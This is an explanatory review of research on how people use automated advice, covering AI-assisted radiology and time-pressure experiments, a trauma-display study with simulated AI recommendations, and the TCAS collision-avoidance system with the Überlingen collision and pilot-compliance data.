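Shared errors between people and AI seem to be common. Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.96 on a general forecasting benchmark and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiments. They tried prompts that told the models to take a contrarian view or correct likely human errors, but the correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. Radiologists and the AI seem to share errors too. Among patients with the same expert verdict, radiologists working without the AI gave higher probabilities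 where the AI's were higher, as one would expect if the same features of an image mislead both.

### Dividing the cases between radiologist and machine

Because the radiologists used the AI's predictions badly, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that radiologists and the AI should mostly work on separate cases. They modelled a system that uses the AI's probability for a patient to assign the case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI. The best assignment depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis relative to the cost of a radiologist's time, which is about $10 per patient.

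For airspace opacity, the AI would decide almost every case if a miss cost less than $100. If a miss cost far more, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. They would receive the uncertain cases, where they did better than the AI but did worse when they saw its predictions. The division of cases with the fewest costly errors would also save about $4.90 of time per patient compared with radiologists reading every case unaided.

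One objection is that this ignores what only the radiologist knows, because the system assigns cases using the image alone. If the AI gives a patient's X-ray a probability of 3%, its result is final and no radiologist reads the note about his cough. In Meehl's example, the equivalent would be predicting that the professor will go to the cinema without checking whether he has broken his leg.

The experiment supports part of this objection. At every level of the AI's prediction, radiologists working without it gave higher probabilities to patients who had the condition than to those who didn't. Their judgment therefore contained useful information that the AI's prediction lacked, even in cases that the system would automate. A statistical combination of the two also scored higher than the AI alone, 0.88 against 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

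The best reply is Grove and Meehl's point about clinicians, that useful information doesn't improve decisions if people use it badly. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, its own assessment was closer to the experts' verdict than that of radiologists who had its help. That is a good reason to automate if the aim is to reduce average error. But the history's average benefit of 4% could come from a few patients for whom it was decisive, while for many others it was irrelevant. A system without the history would get those few patients wrong and have no way to identify them.

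Another way to use the patient's history would be for the radiologist to give her own estimate before seeing the AI's. A formula fitted to past cases would then combine the two, allowing for the information they usually share. Agarwal and colleagues mention this possibility but warn that radiologists might skew their estimates to influence the result. The procedure would also require a radiologist for every patient, which would eliminate the time savings from automation. Those savings are uncertain anyway, because the analysis considers one condition at a time. If the AI rules out an opacity but somebody still has to check the same X-ray for a broken rib, the hospital saves little time. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky have since developed a more general method for deciding when to automate and when to assist.

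### Whether practice corrects the mistakes

There is less reason to separate radiologists from the AI if they can learn to use it better. Martin found that, among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. Training radiologists to judge their own accuracy might therefore help, but Martin found only an association and didn't test any training.

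*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, while diagnostic speed and patient mortality did not change.

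Fewer overrides could mean that the radiologists had learned when the tool was right, or that they had stopped checking it as carefully. The follow-up scans don't show which explanation is correct. When radiologists had diagnosed an embolism against the tool's advice, the radiologist and the tool agreed on 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days that there was no embolism. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, but treatment may have cleared some of the clots by then, and doctors don't order follow-up scans at random.

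## Decisions against the clock: laboratory tasks and trauma doctors

The radiologists could take as long as they liked over each patient. Researchers studying the effect of deadlines have mostly used lay volunteers and simple tasks, which let the researchers set the time limit and know the right answer.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), online volunteers chose medicines for a series of sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, and the volunteer had to find the medicine that treated the most symptoms. Everything needed was on the screen, so nobody had private information. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, and gave a brief reason.

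Some players saw the recommendation along with the puzzle. Others had to answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A third group had no AI, and a fourth got a random mixture of all three arrangements. In the main experiment, with 316 people, some players in each group also saw two timers. One covered the whole 20-minute shift. The other allowed a minute per alien and turned red when it ran out, though players could carry on without a penalty.

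| | Score without timers | Score with timers | Seconds per alien without timers | Seconds per alien with timers | Flawed advice followed without timers | Flawed advice followed with timers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

A score of 1 meant choosing the best medicine every time, and a second-best medicine earned half a point. Without timers, seeing the AI's advice before or after answering made little difference. With timers, players who saw the advice first were faster and followed flawed advice more often than those who answered first, but the two groups scored about the same. The AI also helped more under time pressure, because players without it did much worse with timers than without them.

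At these speeds, a player who sees the advice first treats about 29 aliens in a shift and earns about 22 points, while one who answers first treats about 22 and earns 17. But the player who sees the advice first loses more points through mistakes, nearly 8 against 5. Which order is better depends on whether an alien left untreated is worse off than one given the wrong medicine.

In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues gave the same 159 people both timed and untimed blocks. After a timed block, players kept up much of the pace in untimed ones. How often each person followed flawed advice was also fairly stable between the first and second halves of a session. An exploratory analysis of the main experiment suggests that this stability could be useful. Under time pressure, answering before seeing the advice raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70% for players prone to following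 flawed advice, but mostly slowed the others down.

### Why the first answer tends to stick

Psychologists call the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees *anchoring*. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether more time weakens it. They asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course. Participants saw an AI's prediction from the start and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. For eight of the 36 students, the researchers reversed a correct prediction, so that anyone who had learned the task had grounds to disagree. People disagreed with these predictions 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% of the time with 25. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the data are compatible with a rise of about 2 to 27 percentage points.

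In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants answered spatial reasoning and counting questions alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The more time they had for the final answer, the more likely they were to follow the AI. The effect of changing the time for the first answer depended on the task.

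Less time kept people close to the AI's answer in one experiment and close to their own in the other. Both results make sense if people need time to move away from the first answer they consider. Under a short deadline, an operator who has information the system lacks may therefore rely too much on the advice if they see it first, and too little if they answer before seeing it.

Other results fit this pattern less well. The alien doctors who answered first should have followed flawed advice less often when the timers were on, but if anything they followed it slightly more. The timers shortened both steps at once, which may have obscured the effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images. Their average weight on the AI's advice, measured against estimates they had made without the advice, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time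 pressure. Kokje et al. (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, concluded that no single order suits every use.

Whether it is better to use AI from the start or begin alone can also depend on how much time there is. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), led by Jiayin Zhi, had people write an argumentative essay from a set of documents. According to Fu, who described the study for the University of Chicago, they had either 10 minutes, which was too short, or 30. With 10 minutes, those who had a chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who had to begin alone. With 30 minutes, those who began alone tended to do better.

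### More time does not remove the anchor

A second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues is closer to the situation of an operator who has information the system lacks. The 479 participants saw ten facts about each student, but the AI used only seven. It lacked three of the best predictors: the hours spent studying, the hours spent going out with friends, and whether the student had extra educational support.

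When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people working alone with 25 seconds per student got 62% of cases right. People who had the same 25 seconds but could see the AI's prediction got only 37.5% right, so the time alone did not make up for the effect of the wrong advice. When the screen also told them that the AI's confidence was low, they got 44% right, still well below the accuracy of people working alone.

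Across all cases, the groups were almost equally accurate, at 61% to 62%, because the AI's prediction helped when it was correct. Rastogi and colleagues had hoped to raise accuracy by giving people 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 when it was confident. But without the confidence label, these people agreed with the confident predictions less often than people who had the same time for every case, possibly because spending longest on the AI's weakest cases gave them a low opinion of it. No group tested feature transparency, which might have shown participants where their three extra facts mattered.

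### Hurrying more than the deadline requires

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, compared the pressure of a deadline with the threat of losing money. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice, which was wrong for half of the reviews. In the baseline condition, each correct answer earned 50 cents. In the second, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In the third, people earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

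The threat of a loss made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice, with little effect on accuracy. The time limit slightly lowered accuracy, which Haduong and Smith attribute to unnecessary rushing. People took about 20 seconds per review under the limit, compared with 30 in the other conditions, but they could have kept to their usual pace and still been paid most of the time.

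They also conclude that stress made people rely more on the AI, and one participant admitted doing so. But the results look more like poorer judgment about when to rely on it. Among people who saw explanations written by ChatGPT, the time limit made them less likely to reject wrong advice and less likely to use correct advice to fix a mistake. Greater reliance alone would have made them use correct advice more often. The experiment never combined the time limit with the threat of a loss, although a doctor in an emergency faces both.

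One way to save time is to explain the system before the clock starts. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 72 students steer a simulated ship away from collisions, with eight seconds to act once an aid recommended a turn. Students knew that the rules of the sea favour turning right to pass behind the other ship. An earlier version of the aid had ignored those rules, but the students learned beforehand that the new version took them into account. They followed its wrong advice 68% of the time, compared with 85% in the earlier study.

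That is weak evidence for feature transparency, because the aid and the instructions changed together and the comparison is between two separate studies. Pharmer and colleagues also report that students followed correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, up from 48%, but elsewhere they give the earlier figure as 63%, which would mean no improvement. In a second experiment, displaying the aid's confidence beside each recommendation made no detectable difference.

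### Thirty-five clinicians and twelve injured children

Trauma doctors train to make decisions quickly. When a badly injured child arrives, the team leader may have to decide within minutes whether the child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed a display to support these two decisions and tested it with 35 clinicians from six American health systems.

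They first surveyed 19 doctors at a children's hospital in Washington about what such a display should show. Seventeen wanted recommended treatments, and 15 wanted to see which patient information the system had used, in effect asking for feature transparency. Only three wanted to know how well the system performed.

Each clinician worked online through 12 cases based on real children the hospital had treated, chosen because the need for blood or surgery was hard to predict with a statistical model. A voice recording of about a minute and a half gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings. A countdown then allowed 30 more seconds. For three cases, clinicians had no AI support. For another three, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal ones. For the remaining six, the same display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation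 on each treatment, but only after the recording had ended.

The researchers simulated the AI by writing its recommendations themselves. Each clinician received 12 recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong. The researchers told the clinicians that the system could make mistakes, but not how often. They excluded one person who had technical trouble, which left 816 decisions to analyse.

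| Comparison | Ratio of the odds of a correct decision | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information compared with no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendation compared with no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendation compared with information | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Clinicians without AI were right about 56% of the time, little better than a coin toss, which shows how hard the cases were. Only the display with recommendations clearly improved on that. The experiment does not establish that the recommendations made the difference, because the two AI displays did not differ significantly from each other. The interval for that comparison runs from a slight disadvantage to a doubling of the odds. The information display was also tested on half as many decisions, so the experiment was less likely to detect a benefit from it.

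Neither display changed how long clinicians took to decide. They gave about half of their first answers after hearing the ambulance report and the first vital signs in hospital, but before hearing the examination findings. They later changed only 11% of their answers and ran out of time on eight decisions.

### How much the recommendations changed

Clinicians decided so early that many recommendations came too late to matter. In a third of the decisions with a recommendation, the clinician had already answered and moved on to the next case before it appeared. In nearly half, the clinician saw the recommendation but kept an earlier answer. The recommendation could have affected the final choice in the remaining one in five or so.

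Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that recommendations helped by prompting clinicians to reconsider, but this rarely happened. After seeing a correct recommendation, clinicians corrected a wrong answer in 15 decisions and kept a wrong answer in 51. The 15 corrections make up less than 4% of the 408 decisions in this condition, while accuracy was roughly nine percentage points higher than without AI.

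Much of the improvement seems to have arisen before the recommendations appeared. Final answers that clinicians chose while the recording was still playing were right 64% of the time in the recommendation condition and 55% of the time with the information display, although the two displays worked the same way up to that point. Part of this gap arises because early mistakes that clinicians later corrected no longer count as early answers. But clinicians changed too few answers for that to explain most of the gap, and chance may have played a part. The evidence that recommendations improve decisions is therefore weaker than the odds ratio of 1.80 makes it seem.

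The wrong recommendations did little visible harm. Clinicians saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions, and their final answer matched it in 34. In 26 of those 34, they had already chosen the same wrong answer. They switched to it in only two and gave it as their first answer in the other six. In another 29 decisions, they had already chosen the right answer and kept it. Cao and colleagues' lay participants also tended to keep their first answers. Answering early made clinicians less likely to follow bad advice, but it also kept them from using good advice.

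These were believable mistakes about borderline patients, so they reveal little about how doctors respond to plainly unsafe advice at the bedside. They also don't show whether clinicians can spot advice that is wrong because the system lacks information. The researchers had made the recommendations wrong on purpose, and clinicians had no additional fact that would have exposed the error.

### Early advice or well-informed advice

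In radiology, an AI can analyse the image before the radiologist opens it. A system in a resuscitation room gets most of its information when the team does, or later if somebody has to enter it. At the start it may have only the ambulance report and a first set of vital signs. An early recommendation can still change the plan, but it may be wrong because, for instance, the team has not yet examined a child's abdomen. By the time the system has the result of that examination, the team may already have decided.

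Suppose that clinicians alone are right in 56% of cases, and that they follow any recommendation that arrives before they have decided. A late recommendation that is right 80% of the time but reaches only 20 of 100 clinicians before they decide adds about five correct decisions (20 × [0.80 − 0.56]). An early one that reaches 80 of them adds as many if it is right 62% of the time (80 × [0.62 − 0.56]), and more if it is more accurate than that.

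The calculation leaves out the harm an early error can cause. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that such an error can send a team off to prepare blood for a child who doesn't need it, and people may then be slow to change course. But if children are deteriorating because doctors hesitate, a recommendation is useful only if it comes before the doctors decide.

Continuous support, which researchers have also tried with pilots, partly avoids this choice by organising information as it comes in and leaving any recommendation until later. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest also showing which findings are still missing. Their display showed whether each recorded finding was normal but left out findings that nobody had collected. A system could also estimate how likely a missing result is to change its recommendation, how long the result will take and how the patient might change in the meantime.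 A surgeon needs these estimates to decide whether to wait for a brain scan. The experiment did not test any of these additions.

### Why the clinicians disagreed

Afterwards, 18 of the 35 clinicians said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. An emergency physician in the first group found a conflicting recommendation useful even when it was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think." A surgeon called such conflicts "discomfiting" and said they led to second-guessing.

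Some of those who ignored the recommendations had objections that better accuracy would not resolve. The surgeon argued that many of these decisions rest on values rather than data, and wanted to know whose recommendations the AI had learned from. Even a perfect prediction would omit those values, which are part of the context the system lacks.

Other clinicians feared that overriding the system would bring legal trouble or the distrust of colleagues. Doctors interviewed during the design stage were especially concerned about recommendations that would stay in the patient's record. A surgical trainee expected to be more afraid of going against the AI in real time, but admitted having "no idea how accurate it is". Another trainee thought doctors would manage, since they already disagree with test results that conflict with their clinical judgment.

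Clinicians were much less suspicious of the information display, and one trainee thought it should be "pretty objective". But a display can also mislead if it highlights a fast pulse and omits an injury nobody has looked for, and clinicians may check it less carefully because it doesn't tell them what to do.

### From a recording to a resuscitation room

The experiment had strengths the lay studies lacked. Its participants make these decisions for a living, its cases came from real patients, and listening to a spoken report is much of what a trauma team leader does. It also gives useful evidence that the displays don't slow clinicians down, though in a real trauma room more things compete for their attention.

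The study's evidence about when clinicians decide is harder to apply to real emergencies. Clicking "yes" to a transfusion early in a recording has no consequences for a patient, and the clinician can change the answer a minute later. In a hospital, the same decision sends somebody to fetch blood. Real leaders may therefore wait longer to decide than clinicians did in the study, which would give a late recommendation more chance to help. They may also find it harder to reverse a decision once the team has started work.

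The simulated system also operated under easier conditions than a real one would. It captured every relevant finding as soon as the voice reported it, whereas a real system might transcribe a finding incorrectly or receive it only after someone typed it in. The researchers set its accuracy at 75%, so the improvement they measured doesn't predict what a working model would achieve. The clinicians couldn't examine the child, ask for a measurement to be repeated or notice anything the recording left out, so they lacked most of the private information that a doctor at the bedside would have.

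Each participant also decided alone. At the Washington hospital, a surgeon and an emergency physician lead resuscitations together, and doctors there wanted the whole team to see the display. A leader who overrides a recommendation on a shared screen does so in front of colleagues who have also read it, and may have to use some of the available time to explain why.

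## Collision-avoidance commands in the cockpit

Airline pilots who receive a collision warning have only seconds to act, far less time than a trauma team. They can weigh other advice at length, such as where to divert, but international rules require them to obey this warning at once. The warning comes from the *traffic alert and collision avoidance system* (TCAS), a computer that large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry. TCAS works independently of air traffic control and is a last resort when controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart.

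### From a radio reply to a command

TCAS sends out radio signals, and the transponders of nearby aircraft answer with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives a rough bearing. By repeating this about once a second, the computer can work out how fast the gap is closing:

time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

Two jets ten nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots would reach each other in about 40 seconds. If their altitudes are converging, TCAS typically issues a *traffic advisory* around this point. A voice calls "traffic, traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare to act, but do not manoeuvre yet.

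With about 25 seconds left (the exact time varies with altitude), TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, a command to change or limit the aircraft's vertical speed. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages and choose opposite directions, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

Pilots have five seconds to start responding to the first command, and two and a half seconds for any later one. Suppose an aircraft in level flight gets a climb command 25 seconds before the closest approach. If the pilot reacts after five seconds and pulls up at the standard rate, the aircraft takes another three seconds to reach the required 1,500 feet per minute and gains about 460 feet by the closest approach. If the pilot spends another five seconds thinking, the aircraft gains only about 335 feet.

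### What TCAS leaves out

The most important information TCAS lacks is what the controller has told each crew. Suppose one airliner is climbing fast towards 34,000 feet, where the controller has told it to stop, and another is cruising at 35,000 feet. The controller has separated them correctly, but TCAS does not account for the planned stop. It assumes the climb will continue, predicts a collision and commands "level off". "Level off" commands made up about 65% of the advisories in a large European radar study, so the most common advisory often arises because TCAS lacks information that the crew and the controller both have.

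TCAS cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder. In 2006 a business jet whose transponder was off collided with a Boeing 737 over Brazil, and neither crew received a warning.

TCAS accounts only partly for terrain and aircraft performance. *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a safety study by EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, lists the system's built-in limits. Below about 1,100 feet above the ground, TCAS gives no commands to descend, and below about 1,000 feet it gives no resolution advisories at all. Some aircraft types suppress climb commands at their maximum altitude, but TCAS can still command a manoeuvre that an aircraft cannot perform.

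Controllers usually learn of an advisory only when a pilot reports it. Some countries now send advisories automatically to controllers' screens.

### Fifty seconds over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying Russian schoolchildren to Spain and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One Swiss controller was handling the area from two workstations while a colleague rested. Technicians had switched off the visual collision warning for maintenance, and the telephone lines were out of service. The controller was busy with a delayed flight and noticed the conflict late.

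| Seconds before collision | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | Both TCAS units issue a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly because of crossing traffic |
| 36 | As the Tupolev starts down, its TCAS commands "climb" and the Boeing's commands "descend" |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, then places the other aircraft to the Tupolev's right, when it is to the left |
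| 22 | The Boeing's TCAS commands a faster descent |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller is occupied with the other flight |
| 8 | The Tupolev's TCAS commands a faster climb, and its crew sees the Boeing at about this time |
| 2 | The Tupolev's crew tries to climb |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board |

In the official German investigation's chronology, the controller told the crew to descend before TCAS commanded a climb, and the crew was already acting on the controller's instruction when the command came. Some retellings reverse this order. One pilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the instructor on board answered that the controller was guiding them down. The crew's behaviour fits the laboratory finding that people under time pressure stay close to the first answer they receive, but a single case can't establish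 the cause.

| | Information available | Information missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tupolev crew | The controller's instruction and their own climb command | The Boeing's command to descend |
| Boeing crew | Their own descend command and the radio exchange with the Tupolev | Whether the Tupolev's crew would obey its TCAS |
| Controller | Radar positions on a fallback display | Both TCAS commands |
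| Each TCAS unit | The other aircraft's distance and altitude, and the direction agreed with the other unit | The controller's instruction |

The Tupolev's crew had reason to think that the controller, who could see both aircraft on radar, had better information. Their flight manual also described following controllers' instructions correctly as one of the most important ways to avoid collisions, and TCAS as an additional aid. Other guidance of the time prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory. The investigators concluded that the rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The crew had grounds for following either the controller or TCAS, so it is hard to call their choice simple underreliance.

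TCAS could reverse a command that was not working, but EUROCONTROL explains that the version in use at the time of the Überlingen collision failed to do so when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude. This could happen when one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed a controller, as at Überlingen. A later version detects this situation and can reverse the commands if at least ten seconds have passed since the first command and at least four remain before the predicted collision. At Überlingen, it could have reversed them between 26 and 4 seconds before the collision.

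A near miss in Japan had involved the same conflict between controller and TCAS 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller meant to tell one Japan Airlines jet to descend but gave the instruction to another, Flight 907. Flight 907's TCAS commanded a climb, but the captain followed the controller and descended. The other jet also descended, as its TCAS commanded. Once the aircraft were in sight of each other, Flight 907's crew avoided a collision with a violent manoeuvre that injured 100 people on board. The Japanese investigators asked for a clear rule that pilots follow TCAS over the controller, but their report appeared in July 2002, the month of the Überlingen collision.

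### A rule that settles the conflict in advance

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, changed its rules to state explicitly that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The rules also forbid manoeuvring in the opposite direction to the advisory. This is a *fixed-priority rule*, which sets in advance which source to follow when sources conflict.

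The rule also binds controllers. EATMP's *Interaction ATC and Pilots during an ACAS event* (2002), a European safety leaflet published four months after Überlingen, set out the roles of pilots and controllers. Pilots follow the advisory, tell the controller as soon as possible and return promptly to their cleared altitude afterwards. Once they have reported the advisory, the controller acknowledges it and does not try to change their flight path.

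The main exception is that pilots need not follow an advisory if doing so would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or terrain therefore take precedence over TCAS advisories, which take precedence over the controller's instructions. American guidance has given pilots more discretion. A pilots' forum thread, *Crew ignored TCAS RA* (2016), quotes a Federal Aviation Administration circular that also let pilots decline an advisory if they had definitely seen the aircraft that triggered it and could keep clear. The circular warned that the crew would then be responsible for staying clear, and that the other aircraft might be manoeuvring on its own TCAS command.

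The rule removes pilots' discretion, even though they sometimes know more than TCAS, because the right manoeuvre depends on what the other crew does. Suppose two crews receive opposite commands, and each independently obeys nine times in ten and otherwise goes the other way. In 18% of encounters (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), exactly one crew disobeys and both aircraft move in the same direction. If the other crew will reliably obey, reversing one's own command is always a mistake, whatever the reason.

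After the Überlingen collision, Russia argued that the Boeing's crew could have avoided it because they could hear the controller telling the Tupolev to descend. They could hear this, but if they had climbed instead of descending, and the Tupolev's crew had then obeyed their TCAS instruction to climb, both aircraft would have been climbing.

Coordination is only part of the reason to follow advisories, because in 84% of encounters in the radar study only one aircraft received one. The other reason is that wrongly ignoring an advisory can be much worse than wrongly following one. Following an unnecessary advisory usually means a altitude change of a few hundred feet and some extra work for the controller, though an excessive response can create a new conflict with a third aircraft. Ignoring a necessary one can kill everyone on board. Even if only one advisory in a thousand prevented a collision,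 a crew that was 99% sure its own was unnecessary should still follow it.

The rule has not ended conflicts between TCAS commands and controllers' instructions. In 2011, two aircraft over Switzerland were following opposite TCAS commands when a controller told the one that was climbing to descend. Its crew obeyed the controller, and at one point only 100 feet separated the two aircraft.

### What radar shows about compliance

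In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) studied how often pilots obey these commands. They used a year of EUROCONTROL radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and could judge the pilots' response to 1,032.

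Eight seconds after an advisory, pilots were following it correctly in 38% of cases. Their response was too weak in 24% and excessive in 5%, and in 34% the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction to the command. Among advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds, pilots were following 55% correctly at 12 seconds, and the share in which the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction had halved to 17%.

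When Michalski and Drozdowski looked into the "opposite" cases behind the 34%, most turned out to be late responses by aircraft with high vertical speeds. The figure therefore overstates how many pilots did the opposite of what they were told. The first scoring method ignored the aircraft's initial vertical speed, so it could count a correct response as a failure. For example, if TCAS commands "level off" when an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute, a pilot who takes the permitted five seconds to react and then slows the climb at the standard rate will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute eight seconds after the command.

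They therefore added a second method that allows for the reaction time and the limits on acceleration. By this measure, 55% of pilots were following the advisory after eight seconds, 31% were responding too weakly, 9% were not responding and only 1% had moved the wrong way. The researchers suspect the first method overcounts opposite responses, but say they would need data recorded on the aircraft to be sure.

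More worryingly, pilots correctly followed at most about a third of commands to climb or descend, whichever method the researchers used and however long they waited. The improvement at 12 seconds came mainly from level-off commands, because even a slow pilot eventually levels off. Of 22 aircraft that were in level flight when TCAS issued a climb command, 15 showed no measurable response after eight seconds, although that is a small sample.

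Radar data have other limits. An advisory takes up to three seconds to appear in the data, so "eight seconds" could be as many as 11, according to *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2021), a magazine article on the first edition of the study. Radar measurements of an aircraft's vertical speed can also be wrong.

It is also unclear how much danger the poor responses caused, because there are few cases to compare. Among the closest encounters, the average vertical separation was 407 feet when crews obeyed a descend command (four cases), 295 feet when they responded weakly (twelve cases) and 60 feet when they did the opposite (two cases).

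The first edition's figures spread quickly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder from the international federations of air traffic controllers (IFATCA) and pilots, repeated that 34% had manoeuvred in the opposite direction and called the trend "alarming". The second method, published later, suggests that the main problem is slow and weak compliance, and that outright disobedience is much rarer.

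### What pilots say they did

The radar study did not examine why pilots failed to comply. An earlier survey did, and its figures for non-compliance were much lower. EUROCONTROL and the airlines' association IATA questioned 3,800 pilots at the end of 2016, according to EUROCONTROL's safety study. Of the 1,321 who had received an advisory in the previous five years and answered the follow-up questions, 14.7% said they had been involved in at least one that the crew could not follow or did not follow precisely.

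That figure is a share of pilots. The share of advisories not followed was lower, at about 11%, because some pilots had received several advisories and followed most of them. EUROCONTROL's infographic *TCAS RA not followed* mistakenly gives the pilot figure, 15%, as the share of advisories not followed.

*TCAS RA not followed*, a presentation of the results by Blajev and Drozdowski, breaks down what the crews did instead. Applying its percentages to the 11% gives a rough comparison with the radar data.

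| Response | Radar, first method | Radar, second method | Survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 89% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% | 4% |
| None | Not counted separately | 9% | 5% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% | 1% |

The survey and the second radar method agree closely on opposite responses and differ most on weak ones. The most likely explanation is that pilots who start to climb, but too late or too gently, remember obeying. Pilots may also hesitate to report breaking the rules, even anonymously, and those who chose to answer may not be typical.

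The most common reason pilots gave for not following an advisory, at 45%, was that they had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it by eye. Another 15% said the advisory ended before they could respond, and 11% said they were close to the ground. Only about 4% cited a conflicting instruction from a controller. That is a hopeful sign that pilots have learned the lesson of Überlingen, but the figure is based on only five answers.

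### Why seeing the other aircraft is weak evidence

FlightGlobal reports a warning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that the aircraft a pilot sees out of the window may not be the one that caused the TCAS advisory, and that the view can mislead, especially at night. A sighting may therefore not justify overriding the advisory, even though it seems to give the pilot information beyond the distance, altitude and approximate bearing that TCAS has.

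Pilots can see the right aircraft and still misjudge its movement. EUROCONTROL describes a business jet approaching to land whose crew had seen a small Cessna ahead. When the jet was at about 1,700 feet, TCAS commanded it to climb. The crew kept descending because they could see the Cessna, but they did not realise that it was descending too. After 13 seconds TCAS reversed its command to "descend", and the two aircraft passed at the same altitude, a fifth of a nautical mile apart. The Cessna's pilot did not see the jet until the last moment. If the jet's crew had obeyed the first command, the aircraft would have passed more than 250 feet apart vertically.

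A pilot who sees what looks like a safe gap has weak evidence against the advisory, because a gap can also look safe shortly before a collision. The sighting shows where the other aircraft is, but the decision depends on where it will be in 20 seconds. Although the sighting resembles the hip cast in Meehl's broken-leg example, it is closer to a parole board's impression of a prisoner.

Experience may still teach pilots to trust their eyes over an advisory. Most encounters that trigger an advisory would not have ended in a collision, so a crew that ignores one usually comes to no harm. Advisories are also rare. Drozdowski and Michalski found one for every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years and have little chance to learn from mistakes.

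Pilots seeing the other aircraft cannot explain all the poor compliance. In the survey, 46% of the advisories that crews did not follow came below 3,000 feet, compared with 14% of those they followed, which fits the idea that pilots near airports rely on what they can see. But in the radar data, pilots correctly followed only 14% of climb commands above 29,000 feet, where they are less likely to see the other aircraft in time. This may be partly because aircraft have less power to climb at that height, but nobody has tested that explanation on these data.

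### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

Rewording a command can help pilots follow it correctly, but it doesn't make slow pilots respond faster. An older version of TCAS told pilots to "adjust vertical speed", and many increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it. EUROCONTROL explains that the designers replaced this with "level off, level off", which names the manoeuvre.

Starting with the A380, Airbus connected TCAS to the autopilot. When the autopilot is on, it flies the advisory while the crew monitors it. Otherwise, the pilot flies the advisory by following guidance on the instruments. This addresses the late and weak responses that dominate the radar data. In the earlier example, an autopilot that reacted after one second instead of five would gain another 100 feet. Connecting TCAS to the autopilot was the only measure EUROCONTROL reviewed that could still limit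 the danger after a crew had failed to respond correctly.

Automatic flying also means that the aircraft follows the advisory even if the pilot hesitates, whereas a pilot who hesitates over an ordinary advisory fails to follow it. This is safer when the advisory is right, but when the crew has a valid reason to refuse, such as a terrain warning, they have to notice the problem and intervene within seconds. Skitka's students were poor at noticing when their aid had failed, and a crew that has come to rely on the autopilot could have the same difficulty.

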